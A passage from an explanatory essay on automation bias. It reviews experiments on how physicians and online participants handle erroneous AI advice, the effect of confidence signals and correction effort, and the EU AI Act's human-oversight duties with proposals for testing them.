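The set-up resembled the team's 2025 trial, in which trained physicians scored lower when the advice contained errors. As before, each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. This time, the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors for every physician. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw the nudge, which had two parts.

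The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test cases. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. To produce these, the researchers had three language models from different companies rate their confidence in the recommendation, and averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green at 100%.

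Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. If the three models' confidence scores for a recommendation are 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the light is red. If the third score is 70% instead, the average is 85% and the light is orange.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could be anywhere from very small to about as large as the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in the 2025 trial. Still, none of the AI-literacy studies offers evidence this good that a particular measure improves professionals' decisions.

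The result combines cases with wrong advice and cases with correct advice, and it matters how the benefit was divided between them. The nudge might have helped physicians reject errors, made them more confident in good recommendations, or both. Each kind of advice made up half of the cases, so the two effects must average 7.6 points. The table shows three possible divisions and what each would mean for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

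| Effect when advice is correct | Effect when advice is wrong | Average effect if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| 0 | +15.2 points | +0.8 points |
| −2 points | +17.2 points | −1.0 point |

In the last row, the nudge would have done well in the trial but slightly lowered physicians' average score at work. A hospital might still want it if the errors it prevented were much more dangerous than the ones it caused, but the hospital would need the separate results to decide.

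The errors that researchers planted in the recommendations may also have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in practice. A language model's own errors may be harder for other models to detect, since models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had generated the original recommendations and might well fail to flag its own errors.

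The traffic light is itself a decision aid, so physicians can rely on it too much. If it shows green or orange beside a wrong diagnosis, they may check less than they would without it. A trial could test this by including errors the rating models missed and comparing physicians' scores on those cases with and without the light.

Qazi and colleagues gave both parts of the nudge to the same group, so the trial can't show which part helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it distinguished between cases, unlike the constant "Verify" reminder in Skitka's experiment. A signal that varies can help busy people use their limited time to check the advice most likely to be wrong.

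### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

Small differences in effort can also change how people respond to advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI when corrections took more work. The original study, *Bias in the Loop*, reports more mixed results.

Participants, again recruited online, checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. For each of ten tables, they marked the AI's figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to also type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

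People who had to type a replacement marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more of the AI's mistakes, the result emphasised in the study's abstract, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

The extra work therefore made people more inclined to agree, whether or not the AI was right. This would do most harm where a missed error is much more serious than an unnecessary correction. If a hospital's software lets a doctor accept a recommendation with one click but makes her write a paragraph to reject it, the software encourages her to accept. The hospital could ask for a short reason in both cases. The researchers also suggest having one group of people find the errors and another correct them.

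Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. The prize was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so a larger incentive might work better. But the results also suggest that lack of effort was not the main obstacle. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Training in the subject can provide that understanding, unlike a bonus or a pause.

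The researchers also made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no significant difference to how people handled the remaining seven. In the spacecraft experiments, by contrast, early failures led people to check more. One plausible reason for the difference is that participants who accepted a wrong emissions figure, unlike students in the simulator, got no feedback showing that they had made a mistake.

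This experiment gives employers only weak grounds for assigning people who are sceptical of AI to check its work. Sceptics were more accurate, but four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven would have been right 57% of the time. That gave an advantage to people who were quick to reject suggestions. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and their advantage could disappear with a better AI.

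Designers often add explanations to help people notice when an AI's reasoning is faulty. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias in 2025 and concluded that explanations often fail to reduce it and can strengthen misplaced trust. They recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the advice independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to corroborate.

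An explanation may be more useful if it makes checking faster. A language model could show a doctor the blood result its diagnosis depends on, with a link to the original record, so that she can confirm the result in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the diagnosis is likely gives her more to read but nothing independent to check. Even with the link, she would have to look through the rest of the record for results the model had missed.

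### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, names automation bias. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and many systems used in education, credit scoring and public services. The companies that develop these systems, called providers, must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. To their knowledge, Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), this is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

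Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the Act's high-risk duties, including this one, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 26(2) addresses training more directly, requiring deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority". It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers too would have to make their staff aware of the bias.

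Article 4 is broader. As adopted in 2024, it required providers and deployers of AI systems, high-risk or not, to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that governments encourage such measures instead of the law requiring them, so an employer should check the amended wording before treating a course as a legal requirement.

In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote from the Act's legislative history, the European Parliament called more specifically for safety by design and for human oversight "based on appropriate training" to overcome automation bias. The Act's final recitals, which explain its purpose, omit this passage.

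Laux and Ruschemeier object that the explicit duty falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person handles, how much time they have and what training they get. If a bank gives a loan officer 90 seconds per application, a well-written warning from the software company won't give her time to check.

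Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only requiring them to tell people that the bias exists. That would probably not be enough, since even Skitka's best-briefed students followed many of the wrong directives. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system effectively, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be interpreted as requiring providers to take measures that reduce the bias.

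### Is the awareness duty worth keeping?

An awareness duty is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could look for its effects on decisions instead, but one bad decision does not prove automation bias, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what information staff received and use time stamps to see how long staff spent on each decision.

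Time stamps would be useful against obvious rubber-stamping, such as an official approving 40 long applications in ten minutes. They are weaker evidence that someone checked properly. Logs showed that several students in the spacecraft study who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

Sometimes there is no agreed standard for judging a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court may apply a third standard under discrimination law. An overseer who accepted the system's list could then be biased by one standard and correct by another.

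The duty could also encourage too much suspicion. The Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency to reject an algorithm's good advice, so a provider worried about fines has a reason to design a system that people override too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may deliberately tolerate some human error to keep decisions in human hands. Those errors also harm people, such as an applicant who loses a loan because an official overruled a correct assessment.

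Making staff aware of the bias also does not settle whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. In a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even where a person had the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's awareness duty and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

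Despite these problems, lawmakers have good reason to keep the duty. A briefing costs little and probably prevents some commission errors. The duty also gives regulators grounds to ask what an organisation has done about the bias. And the science is too unsettled for the law to prescribe one remedy for every system. If legislators had made explanations compulsory a few years ago, they would have required a measure that often doesn't work.

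Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to update their measures as evidence accumulates. A standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies. This is more flexible than writing a particular course into law, but a company can tick "staff trained" on a checklist without finding out whether the training worked.

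The strongest safeguard they consider is to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt that lawmakers would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. The cost depends on how precise the test has to be. To estimate the share of wrong advice that staff follow to within about 10 percentage points, an organisation needs at most

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

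pieces of wrong advice. With an aid that is wrong once in 200 cases, it would have to review about 19,200 ordinary cases to find that many. If it planted the errors instead, 48 employees could each receive two. It would need somewhat more in practice, because two responses from the same person are not independent, and it would have to intercept the planted errors before they affected anyone.

Such a test works only where the organisation knows the right answer, so it would suit misread scans better than disputed hiring decisions. It should also record how often staff reject correct advice, so that an organisation can't pass just because its staff distrust all advice.
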